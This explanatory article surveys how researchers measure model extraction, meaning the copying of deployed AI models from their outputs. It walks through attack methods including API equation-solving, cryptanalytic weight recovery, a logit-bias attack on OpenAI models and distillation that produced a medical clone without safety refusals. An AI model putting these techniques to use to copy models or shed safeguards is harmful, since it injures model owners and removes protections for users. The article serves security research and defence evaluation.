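# Measuring whether a deployed AI model can be copied from its outputs

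## What it means to copy a model, and what a measure has to specify

Companies that build AI models usually keep them on their own servers and sell access. A customer sends an input through a website or an application programming interface (API) and receives an output, such as a label for a photograph or a paragraph of text. The customer never sees the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. But the customer can store the outputs and train a second model on them until it responds much as the first one does. Researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. *Model Extraction*, a threat description from the American policy research organisation RAND, rates the difficulty of extraction as low to moderate and its consequences for the owner as high.

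Papers variously call the deployed model the victim, target or teacher, and the model that learns from its outputs the surrogate, substitute or student. More plainly, they are the original and the clone. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and engineers have long used it to compress a large model into a smaller one. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* uses "adversarial" for distillation that the owner has not authorised. An attacker who sees only outputs is doing what roboticists call behavioural cloning, which is supervised training to reproduce what another agent did or answered in recorded situations.

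### The procedure

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, break the work into query generation, response collection and training. The attacker writes or gathers inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, sends each one to the original $M$ and stores the reply. Training then searches for the clone $M'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M'(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

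where $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the clone's output departs from the recorded one. Afterwards the attacker, or a researcher playing the attacker, gives both models fresh inputs and compares the results.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, carried out the whole sequence for about 12 dollars. They sent 48,000 medical questions from public datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical language model that they reached only through its query interface, and recorded the answers. They then trained LLaMA-3 8B, a general model whose weights anyone can download, on 25,000 of the resulting question-answer pairs. They used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so a single graphics processor was enough.

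A clone of this kind is an approximation. Someone who breaks into a company's servers and copies the weight files has the original model and needs no queries. In training data recovery, an attacker prompts a model until it reproduces passages from its training text, which may include someone's email address. The attacker obtains that text but no working model. Zhao and colleagues classify both data recovery and prompt theft as model extraction, so a reader who sees a success rate for "extraction" should check what the attacker obtained.

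### Who wants the measurement

Owners want to know whether a rival can cheaply copy a model that was expensive to build, and whether a defence is worth the inconvenience it causes paying customers. Some attackers don't want to compete with the owner. RAND points out that an attacker can look for weaknesses in a clone before turning to the original. The US government has taken an interest too. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers by name. Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that lawmakers of both parties want federal guidance on the subject.

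Safety researchers worry that a clone may keep the original's abilities but lack its safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI gives the example of an attacker who distils a model's computer security skills and uses the clone for attacks that the original would have refused to help with. Jahan and Sun measured a similar effect. They gave their models 50 harmful medical prompts, and Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, marked 86% of the clone's replies unsafe, compared with 66% for the original and 46% for LLaMA-3, the clone's base model, before training. On 5,000 machine-written harmful prompts, the figures were 65%, 49% and 48%, in the same order. The clone's training questions were all harmless, so it had few refusals, if any, to imitate.

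The result is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. LLaMA-3 already answered 78% of the 50 prompts without refusing, so much of the clone's lack of caution was present before the attack. By Jahan and Sun's count, the original gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a 66% unsafe rate unless the classifier was also flagging refusals and warnings.

### Accuracy, agreement and equivalence

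What makes a copy good depends on what the attacker wants it for. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) drew the distinctions that later papers still use.

Task accuracy is how often the clone is right, judged against the true answers. A thief who wants a product to sell needs nothing more, and will be glad if the clone avoids some of the original's mistakes. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is how often the clone gives the same output as the original, right or wrong. This is what the attacker with the practice range needs, since an input that fools a faithful clone is more likely to fool the original as well. For models that return labels, agreement over $n$ test inputs is

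$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[M'(x_i) = M(x_i)\big]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not.

Suppose an original and its clone are each right 90% of the time. If they make identical mistakes, they agree on 100% of inputs; if their mistakes never fall on the same input, they agree on 80%. Task accuracy is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Agreement, in turn, doesn't show the direction of a difference. In Jahan and Sun's test, the clone and the original received the same verdict, safe or unsafe, on 40 of the 50 harmful prompts, or 80%. The clone was unsafe on 43 prompts and the original on 33, so only the clone was unsafe in all ten disagreements.

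A clone is exactly equivalent to the original if it gives the same output on every possible input. Its weights can differ. In the common type of network that Jagielski and colleagues studied, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so queries cannot reveal which version the owner holds. Testing cannot confirm equivalence without trying every input. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even for someone who has both sets of weights, so no known efficient method works for all networks. They also constructed networks that an attacker could recover only with a number of queries exponential in the network's width. Any claim of efficient exact recovery therefore depends on assumptions about how the original is built.

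### When the output is prose

Counting how often the copy's output exactly matches the original's works for labels but not for free text. Two correct explanations of a diagnosis may share few words. A language model that samples its replies at random will often word the same answer differently the second time, so the original would score badly even against itself.

Researchers use proxies to measure how closely a copy's replies match the original's. Similarity scores compare the two texts directly. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, BERTScore compares meaning token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and cosine similarity compares numerical summaries of whole passages. Researchers can also use a judge model, another language model that reads both replies and rates how well they match, but it adds its own errors to the result. If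 the service reveals probabilities, they can instead measure the distance between the two models' output distributions, which are the probabilities each model assigns to every possible next token. This picks up differences that a single pair of replies would miss.

The substitute measures can disagree. Jahan and Sun claim "strong fidelity" on harmless prompts. Their clone was slightly closer to the original than untuned LLaMA-3 was by cosine similarity (0.35 against 0.32), but further from it by BERTScore (0.42 against 0.50). Readers need the untuned model's scores to tell whether training made the clone any more like the original.

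The 2025 surveys list many more quantities. For language models, Zhao and colleagues list agreement rate, consistency on particular patterns of behaviour, correlation of benchmark results, and perplexity similarity, which is based on how well each model predicts the other's text. For defences, their measures include the extra cost to an attacker and how often the defence wrongly flags honest customers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), by much the same group, covers machine learning at large and lists extraction accuracy, fidelity, efficiency per query, transfer to related tasks, and similarity of parameters. It also lists how often a defence succeeds and how well it holds up against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes method to get round it.

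Some of these entries overlap or are misleading. The broader survey defines extraction accuracy as how well the clone mimics the original's predictions, so the term refers to agreement, although "accuracy" suggests correctness. Parameter similarity would give a lower score to a network that had only been rescaled as described above. The survey also states that the field has no standard framework for evaluation.

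### Five conditions behind every figure

A figure for how well a model resists copying depends on the attacker's aim, what they already have, the test inputs, the output channel and the query budget.

Once the aim is set, the evaluator has to choose the inputs on which to compare the two models. The survey *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) found that most evaluations of agreement use the task's ordinary test set, although one group generated a billion queries to cover the whole input space. The ordinary test set is suitable for measuring theft, because a thief will use the clone for ordinary work. But evaluators can learn little from it about agreement on rare or hostile inputs, which are the ones that matter for security and safeguards.

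The output channel is what the service returns. Jagielski and colleagues rank classifier outputs from the bare label, through confidence scores for some or all of the labels, to the raw numbers from which the model computes those scores. An attacker generally does better with more of this information. A language model may return text, token probabilities, or a reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer and that providers often hide or summarise. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) argues for describing the entire interface, including what the attacker may send. For instance, some services let a customer write the opening words of the model's reply. Anthropic removed that option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and many providers have restricted access to token probabilities,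 so a resistance figure applies only to the interface tested, as it was on the date of the test.

The query budget limits how much the attacker may use the original model, measured in queries, tokens or dollars. Libon and colleagues separate it from what they call the data budget, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. Good prompts are hard to produce, but repeating one takes only another call. An attacker with more calls than prompts can resend the prompts that got poor answers, while one with fewer calls than prompts has to choose which to send. Most earlier studies sent every prompt exactly once, so they covered neither situation.

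What the attacker already has may matter as much as the budget. Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022) note in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* that attackers who hold data from the problem's domain need fewer queries and can manage with labels alone. A capable pretrained model helps even more, since it may score well before it has seen any of the original's outputs. The no-access baseline is the score the same attacker would reach with the same resources but without those outputs. The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance from this baseline to the original's score that the clone covers.

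Whether to count the attacker's computation depends on what the measure is for. Libon and colleagues treat it as free because the provider has no control over it. That is reasonable for testing a defence, but a comparison between copying a model and building a comparable one independently has to include the cost of computing.

### A curve of score against budget

With the other conditions held fixed, the clone's score still depends on how many queries the attacker makes, so the natural result of a measurement is a curve of score against queries. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) expresses an attacker's goal as a (t, q) extraction, meaning one that reaches agreement of at least t within q queries, and each such pair is one point on the curve.

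Jagielski and colleagues measured three points on each of four curves, one for each combination of two originals and two attackers. The originals were image classifiers, one for photographs in ten categories (the CIFAR-10 dataset, 95.75% accurate) and one for house numbers (SVHN, 97.36% accurate). One attacker trained a copy only on images the original had labelled. The other used MixMatch, which also learns from unlabelled images by predicting their labels.

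| Task and attacker | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labelled images only | 53.4 / 53.6 | 73.5 / 74.0 | 86.5 / 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 88.0 / 88.8 | 90.6 / 91.4 | 93.3 / 94.0 |
| SVHN, labelled images only | 79.3 / 79.5 | 89.5 / 89.9 | 94.3 / 94.7 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.8 / 96.4 | 96.9 / 97.5 | 97.1 / 97.6 |

*Task accuracy / agreement with the original, in per cent.*

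Each column shows the score reached with a fixed budget, and each row shows the budget needed to reach a given score. Extraction resistance is the second of these, the budget that an attacker with stated access and resources needs to reach a stated likeness to the original. Reaching about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 takes about 4,000 queries without the unlabelled images and fewer than 250 with them. An owner who had tested only the attacker without those images, at 250 queries, would have seen a clone that was wrong nearly half the time and might well have called the classifier hard to copy.

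The choice of queries also affects the curve. For small language models meant to run on local devices, *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (2026) reports that when the attacker wrote prompts to cover distinct clusters of subject matter, text-similarity scores climbed quickly between 100 and 300 queries and then leveled off. With the unmodified queries, the scores barely improved as the attacker sent more.

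All such curves describe only the attacks that people have tried. A better attack can only lower the smallest budget known to work, so measured resistance is an upper estimate of the budget the most capable attacker would need. Libon and colleagues therefore ask anyone who proposes a defence to report results at several budgets and under several kinds of access.

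## Classifiers sold as prediction services: accuracy, agreement and exact recovery

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML would train a classifier on a customer's data and host it for a fee. Google and BigML also let the customer charge other people for predictions. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that someone who bought such predictions could often work out the model behind them. They used only the public interfaces of Amazon and BigML to attack models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's.

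### Solving for the model

The simplest of their originals was logistic regression, which multiplies each of an input's $d$ features by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}} \quad\text{so}\quad \ln\frac{M(x)}{1-M(x)} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

An attacker who receives $M(x)$ can compute the left side of the second equation. That leaves a linear equation in which only the $d$ weights and the constant are unknown, so $d+1$ independent queries give the whole model. Extracting the two-class models that Tramèr and colleagues trained for local tests took 41 queries on average and at most 113. At Google's prices that would have cost less than ten cents.

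Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits took 650 queries and cost 7 cents. Copying a model that predicted income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, partly because the attackers first had to find out how Amazon sorted numerical inputs into ranges. The number of queries depended on the size of the model, not on the amount of training data, so a customer could have Amazon train a model on a very large dataset and then copy it for a few cents.

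BigML sold access to decision trees, which put an input through a series of tests and return the label at the end of the path. A tree gives the attacker no equations to solve, but BigML also returned a confidence score. Most endpoints of a tree had different scores, so the score usually revealed which path the input had taken. Tramèr and colleagues changed one feature at a time and watched for the score to change. They mapped a 26-endpoint tree for judging credit applicants this way in 1,150 queries and about ten minutes.

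Copying took more queries when the services returned only labels, without probabilities. Attackers then needed 827 queries on average to match a two-class model on 99% of tested inputs. For models with more classes, they needed 26,000 queries instead of 260. For small neural networks, 108,200 queries gave 99.2% agreement on test data, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that this would save an attacker any money over paying for predictions. Rounding the probabilities to two or three decimals hindered copying much less than removing them did.

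### Realistic inputs and uniform inputs

Tramèr and colleagues used two error measures to compare a clone with the original model. Test error is the share of ordinary test inputs on which the two give different labels. Uniform error is the same share for inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range of possible feature values, and 10,000 such inputs gave a stable estimate. Each error is one minus the agreement on the same set of inputs.

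| Original | Queries | Agreement on test inputs | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 2,225 weights | 1,112 | 98.17 | 94.32 |
| Neural network, 2,225 weights | 2,225 | 98.68 | 97.23 |
| Neural network, 2,225 weights | 11,125 | 99.96 | 99.99 |
| Tree, steak preferences | 3,652 | 92.45 | 86.40 |
| Tree, email spam | 42,324 | 87.20 | 100.00 |
| Tree, email spam, blank features allowed | 21,808 | 99.70 | 100.00 |

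*Results from Tramèr and colleagues, in per cent.*

The copy of the neural network made with 1,112 queries disagreed with the original three times as often on uniform inputs as on test inputs. The boundaries between classes are in slightly different places in the two models, which disagree only on inputs that fall between those boundaries. Uniform inputs can fall anywhere, including there. Tramèr and colleagues also found more disagreement on uniform inputs in their label-only attacks, and suggested that real examples tend to lie far from the boundaries.

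The spam tree shows the opposite pattern, with a clone that matched the original on every uniform input but got one in eight real emails wrong. Real emails probably occupy a small part of the input space. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 100, nearly all real emails have a value below 1, and the clone has missed every test the tree applies there. Only about 1% of uniform inputs would reach the missing part of the tree, but nearly all real emails would. The attackers closed most of the gap by sending inputs with some features blank. BigML answered these from partway down the tree, which exposed tests that complete inputs had not revealed.

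Neither measure is a stricter version of the other. A score on uniformly sampled inputs covers the input space evenly, but most of that space consists of inputs no customer would send. For photographs, nearly all of it is visual noise.

### How accuracy limits agreement

The accuracies of the original and the clone limit how far the two can agree. Suppose the original is 90% accurate and the clone 88%, so that on 1,000 inputs the original makes 100 errors and the clone 120. If they never err on the same input, they disagree on 220 inputs, and agreement is 78%. If the clone repeats all 100 of the original's errors, with the same wrong answers, they disagree only on the clone's other 20 errors, and agreement is 98%. With three or more labels, the clone could instead give different wrong answers on those 100 inputs, and agreement would be 88%.

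For an original with accuracy $a$ and a clone with accuracy $b$, where $a+b$ is at least 1, the limits are

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a-b|$$

These limits get closer together as both models become more accurate, so two very accurate classifiers will agree on most inputs even if neither has copied the other. Jagielski and colleagues' best clone of the house-number classifier was 97.07% accurate, the original was 97.36% accurate, and the two agreed on 97.61% of the test images. Any two classifiers with these accuracies would agree on at least 94.4% of the images.

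The same three figures also put an upper limit on how many of the original's mistakes the clone copied. Per 10,000 images, the original makes 264 errors and the clone makes 293, for a total of 557, and the two disagree on 239 images. Each disagreement involves at least one error, so at most 318 errors fall on images where the two agree. A copied mistake counts as two errors, one by each model, so the clone repeated at most 159 of the original's 264 mistakes, or about 60%. An attacker who studied the clone to find the original's weaknesses would miss a large part of them.

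Jagielski and colleagues also tried their attack on a much larger original, an image classifier with 193 million weights trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They used the original to label all of ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, and trained a clone on those labels. The clone's five best guesses included the correct category for 94.3% of test images, compared with 97.2% for the original, and its top-five agreement with the original was 96.2%. But a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's public labels, without any queries, reached 93.7% and 95.1%, so the 1.3 million queries raised accuracy by only about half a point and agreement by about one point.

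### Random training as a ceiling

Some disagreement would remain even if the attacker had the original model's training data. A neural network usually starts training from random weights and processes the examples in random order. Graphics processors add variation because they don't always carry out the same calculation in exactly the same way. Two training runs on identical data therefore produce different networks.

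Jagielski and colleagues measured how randomness in training limits agreement between a copy and the original. They used networks that were about 90% accurate on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They gave the attacker the original's exact training images and settings, and repeated the attack ten times. Agreement on the test set was 93.4%, and rose only to 93.7% when the attacker also used the same random starting weights and order of examples. Variation in the processor alone caused the copy and the original to disagree on about one image in sixteen.

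The ceiling was much lower away from ordinary inputs. Without the shared random settings, agreement was 67.1% on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier err, and 60.2% on uniform inputs. An agreement figure is therefore best compared with what retraining on the same data would give on the same inputs, rather than with 100%. On this task, a clone at 93% is about as close as ordinary training could get.

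Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof about learning methods that use data only through averages, which include the usual training algorithms. To copy a deep network with random weights, these methods need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the network's depth. The proof does not apply to networks in use, because their weights are no longer random after training.

In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (2025), Xiao, Hu and colleagues found a similar limit on agreement, then exceeded it by changing how the clone learns. When they gave an existing attack every detail of how the original had been trained, the clone still agreed with the original on only 94.25% of CIFAR images. They then used some of the queries to estimate the weights in the original's lower layers and started the clone from those estimates instead of random numbers. They also made each layer of the clone five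 times as wide as the original's, and finished by training the clone further on all the answers collected.

With an attack that generates its own artificial images, agreement on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.35% to 98.99%. The wider layers alone raised agreement to 97.92%. The clone and the original were each wrong on 9.87% of the test images, so by the same arithmetic as before, the clone repeated at least 90% of the original's mistakes. This clone is a much closer copy than the clone of the house-number classifier, although their agreement figures differ by little more than one percentage point.

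The attack had a budget of 50 million queries, which would have cost 5,000 dollars at Amazon's 2016 price, to copy a classifier trained on 50,000 images. With the same improvements, an attacker who drew on a pool of 50,000 real images reached only 87.86%. The limit that Jagielski and colleagues found applies to ordinary retraining, and an attacker who can afford enough queries and trains the clone differently can exceed it.

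The improved clone's higher agreement with the original also made it more useful for further attacks. Xiao and colleagues altered Fashion-MNIST images to fool the clone, then tested them on the original. Before the improvement, the clone agreed with the original on 58.6% of test images, and 18.6% of the altered images that fooled the clone also fooled the original. When agreement rose to 94.3%, that share rose to 97.0%.

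They also trained some original models to resist copying by rewarding large weights during training. On Fashion-MNIST, this cut the improved clone's agreement with the original from 94.3% to 29.5% and lowered the original's accuracy by 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, agreement fell only from 99.0% to 88.1%, and the original's accuracy fell by 1.8 points. They used the same attacks as on undefended models, so an attacker who adapts to the defense might do better.

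### Recovering the weights of small networks

To achieve exact equivalence, the attacker instead solves for the model's weights, as Tramèr and colleagues did for logistic regression. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) traces work on this problem to 1991, long before prediction services existed.

Neural networks are not linear, but a common type is linear in pieces. Its neurons apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one layer of such neurons and a single output computes

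$$M(x) = c + \sum_j a_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x + b_j)$$

where $w_j$ holds the weights into neuron $j$ and $a_j$ is the weight out of it. While no neuron switches on or off, the output changes in a straight line as the input changes. The attacker moves the input along a line until the slope of the output suddenly changes, which marks the point where some neuron $j$ switches. The attacker then measures the slope in every input direction on both sides of that point. All the other neurons contribute the same amount on both sides, so the difference between the slopes comes from neuron $j$ alone and equals $a_j w_j$, apart from its sign.

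If a neuron has incoming weights 2 and 4 and an outgoing weight of 3, the slopes in the two input directions change by 6 and 12 when it switches. From this the attacker learns that the incoming weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, which is enough for exact equivalence because the outgoing weight can be rescaled to compensate. Further queries show which side of the switching point the neuron is active on. Once the attacker has the whole layer, they can find the remaining weights by solving a set of linear equations.

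Jagielski and colleagues carried this out on networks that classify handwritten digits. For networks of up to 50,000 weights, the clone gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 weights, agreement was 99.98% after about 1.2 million queries. About one slope measurement in 10,000 was wrong, and those errors spread through the later steps.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, extended the method to deeper networks. They compared the task to breaking a cipher, in which an analyst chooses inputs, studies the outputs and works out the secret key. After recovering one layer, the attacker can calculate what that layer passes on, and so can move to the next. They also replaced label agreement with a numerical measure. Two models $f$ and $g$ are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs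 $S$ if

$$\Pr_{x\in S}\big[\,|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\,\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

so their outputs differ by no more than $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. With $\delta=0$, $\varepsilon$ covers the worst case over the whole set.

The new measure revealed differences that label agreement had missed. On a network of 100,480 weights, the attack by Jagielski and colleagues had a worst-case output error of about 34, even though it had scored 99.98% label agreement on a network of similar size. The 2020 attack reduced the error to about 0.00000004, using about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight, in less than an hour.

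The attack works only if the attacker knows the network's architecture (the number and size of its layers), can send any input, and receives the complete output at 64-bit precision. Such precision was plausible, since Amazon's service returned 16 significant digits in 2016. Every neuron must also use ReLU, the only one of these conditions that Carlini and colleagues considered fundamental.

Later researchers have tried to remove these conditions. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), better methods for finding the signs of the weights led one group to report recovering a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights, which is still less than a hundredth of the size of the Instagram classifier. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) notes that owners usually keep the architecture secret too, and examines whether an attacker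 can copy a network without knowing it. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) examines the same question for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and cites work presented at the CRYPTO 2026 conference on neurons with non-linear activations.

Services that return only labels remain harder to copy. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this case, but cites a paper that questions whether the number of steps stays manageable as networks grow. Kurian and Aysu presented a way of training networks to withstand weight recovery, which they called the first such defence. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports an attack that defeats it. Zhao and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing theory could not quantify the fundamental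 limits of extraction.

### One layer of a production language model

These methods do not work on large language models. A language model takes tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change the input by a tiny amount to measure a slope. It also contains components that the attacks cannot handle, and it is far larger than the models they were used on. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes an attack on only the last layer, which is linear.

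A language model first turns a prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every token, called a logit:

$$z(p) = W\,g(p)$$

A final step converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than $h$. LLaMA 65B, an open model on which the researchers tested the attack, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an $h$ of 8,192.

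With a vocabulary of three tokens and $h=2$, each set of logits would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. Two points in different directions would fix the plane, and a third would add no new direction. In a real model, replies likewise stop adding directions once the attacker has $h$ independent ones, which reveals $h$. The space they span determines $W$ up to an unknown $h\times h$ matrix $G$, so the attacker obtains $WG$. Rounding errors add small extra directions, but a sharp drop in size separates them from the real ones.

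No provider known to the researchers returned complete logits. OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers added a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five beside the token that was already likeliest, $R$. If $y$ is the log-probability returned, then for each lifted token $i$

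$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

because the conversion to probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token's logit. Each query thus gave four logits relative to $R$, accurate to about 23 bits. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave a full set of logits for one prompt, and the attack needed more than $h$ prompts.

| OpenAI model | $h$ | Cost of finding $h$ | Error in recovered layer | Cost of recovering layer |
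|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

*These results are from Carlini, Paleka and colleagues. The error is the root mean square difference between the recovered and true weights, using the best choice of* $G$.

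OpenAI approved the experiment in advance and confirmed all five values of $h$. To protect the weights, the researchers did not recover the last layers of three models, and they deleted the data they had collected from the others. Recovering the last layer took fewer than 20 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for babbage.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other measures, that providers stop customers from using the bias and the log-probabilities in the same query, since using both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. The attack would still have been possible, because an attacker with only the bias setting can keep adjusting it until a token is as likely as the most likely one. This gave logits accurate to 18 bits at 3.7 queries each, compared with a quarter of a query each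 before. The dollar figures are based on the interfaces and prices of early 2024, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the first three models in the table.

An attacker who has recovered only the last layer, $W$, cannot use it to answer prompts. In LLaMA 65B, this layer holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The attacker would also need the rest of the model, which computes $g(p)$, the prompt-dependent part that is multiplied by $W$. Task accuracy and agreement cannot be measured because there is no working clone to test. The attacker does learn the model's width, which roughly indicates its overall size.

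Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers below, which are nonlinear. They also left open whether recovering weights in this way poses a greater threat to owners than distillation does.

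## Text models built on BERT: how much the clone owes to the original

An attacker who wants to copy a text model usually starts with a model that has already been trained, rather than with random weights. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, learned general patterns of English by predicting missing words in a large body of text, and anyone can download it. A company that wants a sentiment classifier adds one small layer to BERT and fine-tunes it, which means training the whole network a little further on labelled examples. If a rival starts from the same download, most of what the two models have learned about English is the same before the rival sends any queries.

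### Copying with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tested how well such a rival could do without any data from the original's task. They fine-tuned BERT-large, the larger of BERT's two sizes, on four tasks. In SST2, the model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. In MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, it picks out the answer to a question from a paragraph, and in BoolQ, it answers a yes-or-no question about a paragraph.

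The attackers sent two kinds of query. Some were random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary, such as "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", to which the original model assigned a 77% probability of being negative. Others were real Wikipedia sentences or paragraphs. For tasks with two inputs, the attackers used simple rules to make the second input from the first. For MNLI, they replaced three words of the first sentence. For SQuAD and BoolQ, they drew random words from the paragraph and put a typical opening word such as "what" or "is" in front, so the questions were nonsense even when the paragraph was real.

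| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Clone, random words | Clone, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 / 92.8 | 91.4 / 94.9 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 / 80.4 | 77.8 / 82.2 |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | training failed | 66.8 / 72.5 |
| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | not reported | 72.7 / 84.7 |

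*Results from Krishna and colleagues. The original's column gives task accuracy; the clones' columns give task accuracy / agreement with the original. SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that shares words with the right one; the rest are percentages.*

Except in the last row, the attackers sent as many queries as the original had training examples. The costs are estimates based on Google's rates for sentiment and entity analysis, because Google sold no service for the other three tasks. Withholding probabilities hardly hindered the attack. When the original returned only labels, the Wikipedia clones lost 0.1 points of accuracy on SST2, 0.7 on MNLI and 0.8 on BoolQ.

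Krishna and colleagues also trained five versions of the original SQuAD model, differing only in their random starting point, which give a baseline for the clone's agreement. On SQuAD's held-out questions, pairs of these retrained models agreed at 90.4 F1, not far above the 86.6 between the Wikipedia clone and its original. On new nonsense questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the retrained pairs agreed at only 53.0, while the clone and its original agreed at 59.2. On random words, the figures were 41.2 and 50.5 respectively. The clones had therefore reproduced some of the original's peculiar responses to nonsense, which a model trained only on the real data would not have.

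### What the attacker's own model contributed

The same queries produced very different clones when the attacker started from a different model. Replacing the attacker's BERT-large with the smaller BERT-base lowered accuracy on MNLI from 77.8% to 72.5% and the SQuAD score from 86.1 to 81.2. Using a smaller original while the attacker kept BERT-large lowered them by only 1.5 and 1.9 points. Starting from XLNet, a stronger public model than BERT, raised the clone's SQuAD score to 89.2, within 1.4 points of the original's. That improvement came from the attacker's starting model, since both attackers trained on a BERT-large original's answers to the same kind of query.

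Krishna and colleagues then tested an attacker without a pretrained language model. They used QANet, a small question-answering network that started from random weights, apart from a public table of word meanings. Trained on SQuAD's real questions, QANet scored 79.6 with the true answers and 79.5 with the original's answers, so it had enough capacity to learn the task, and the original's answers were as useful for training as the true ones. Trained on nonsense questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, it scored 58.9, a drop of more than 20 points. BERT-large lost only 4.5 points from the same change, because pretraining made up for most of what the nonsense questions lacked.

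This makes a clone's score difficult to interpret. A score of 86.1 out of 90.6 shows the owner that someone can build a good competing model, but not how much the clone learned from the service's outputs. The score would also rise each time a better public model appeared, even if the owner changed nothing.

### The no-access baseline

To separate the two contributions, an evaluator needs the no-access baseline, the attacker's score without the original's outputs. As a formula, the performance gap recovered is

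$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{clone}-\text{baseline}}{\text{original}-\text{baseline}}$$

Suppose the original scores 90 and the clone 84. If the attacker could have reached 60 without access to the original, access added 24 of a possible 30 points, or 80%. If the attacker could have reached 80 without it, access added 4 of a possible 10 points, or 40%. In both cases, the clone's score is 93% of the original's.

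Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) devised the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to study whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned the strong model on the weak model's answers and measured how far its score rose from the weak model's towards the score it reached when fine-tuned on true answers. A student that copies its teacher perfectly scores 0 in their setting, where the weak teacher's score is the baseline, but 1 in model extraction, where the teacher's score is the target.

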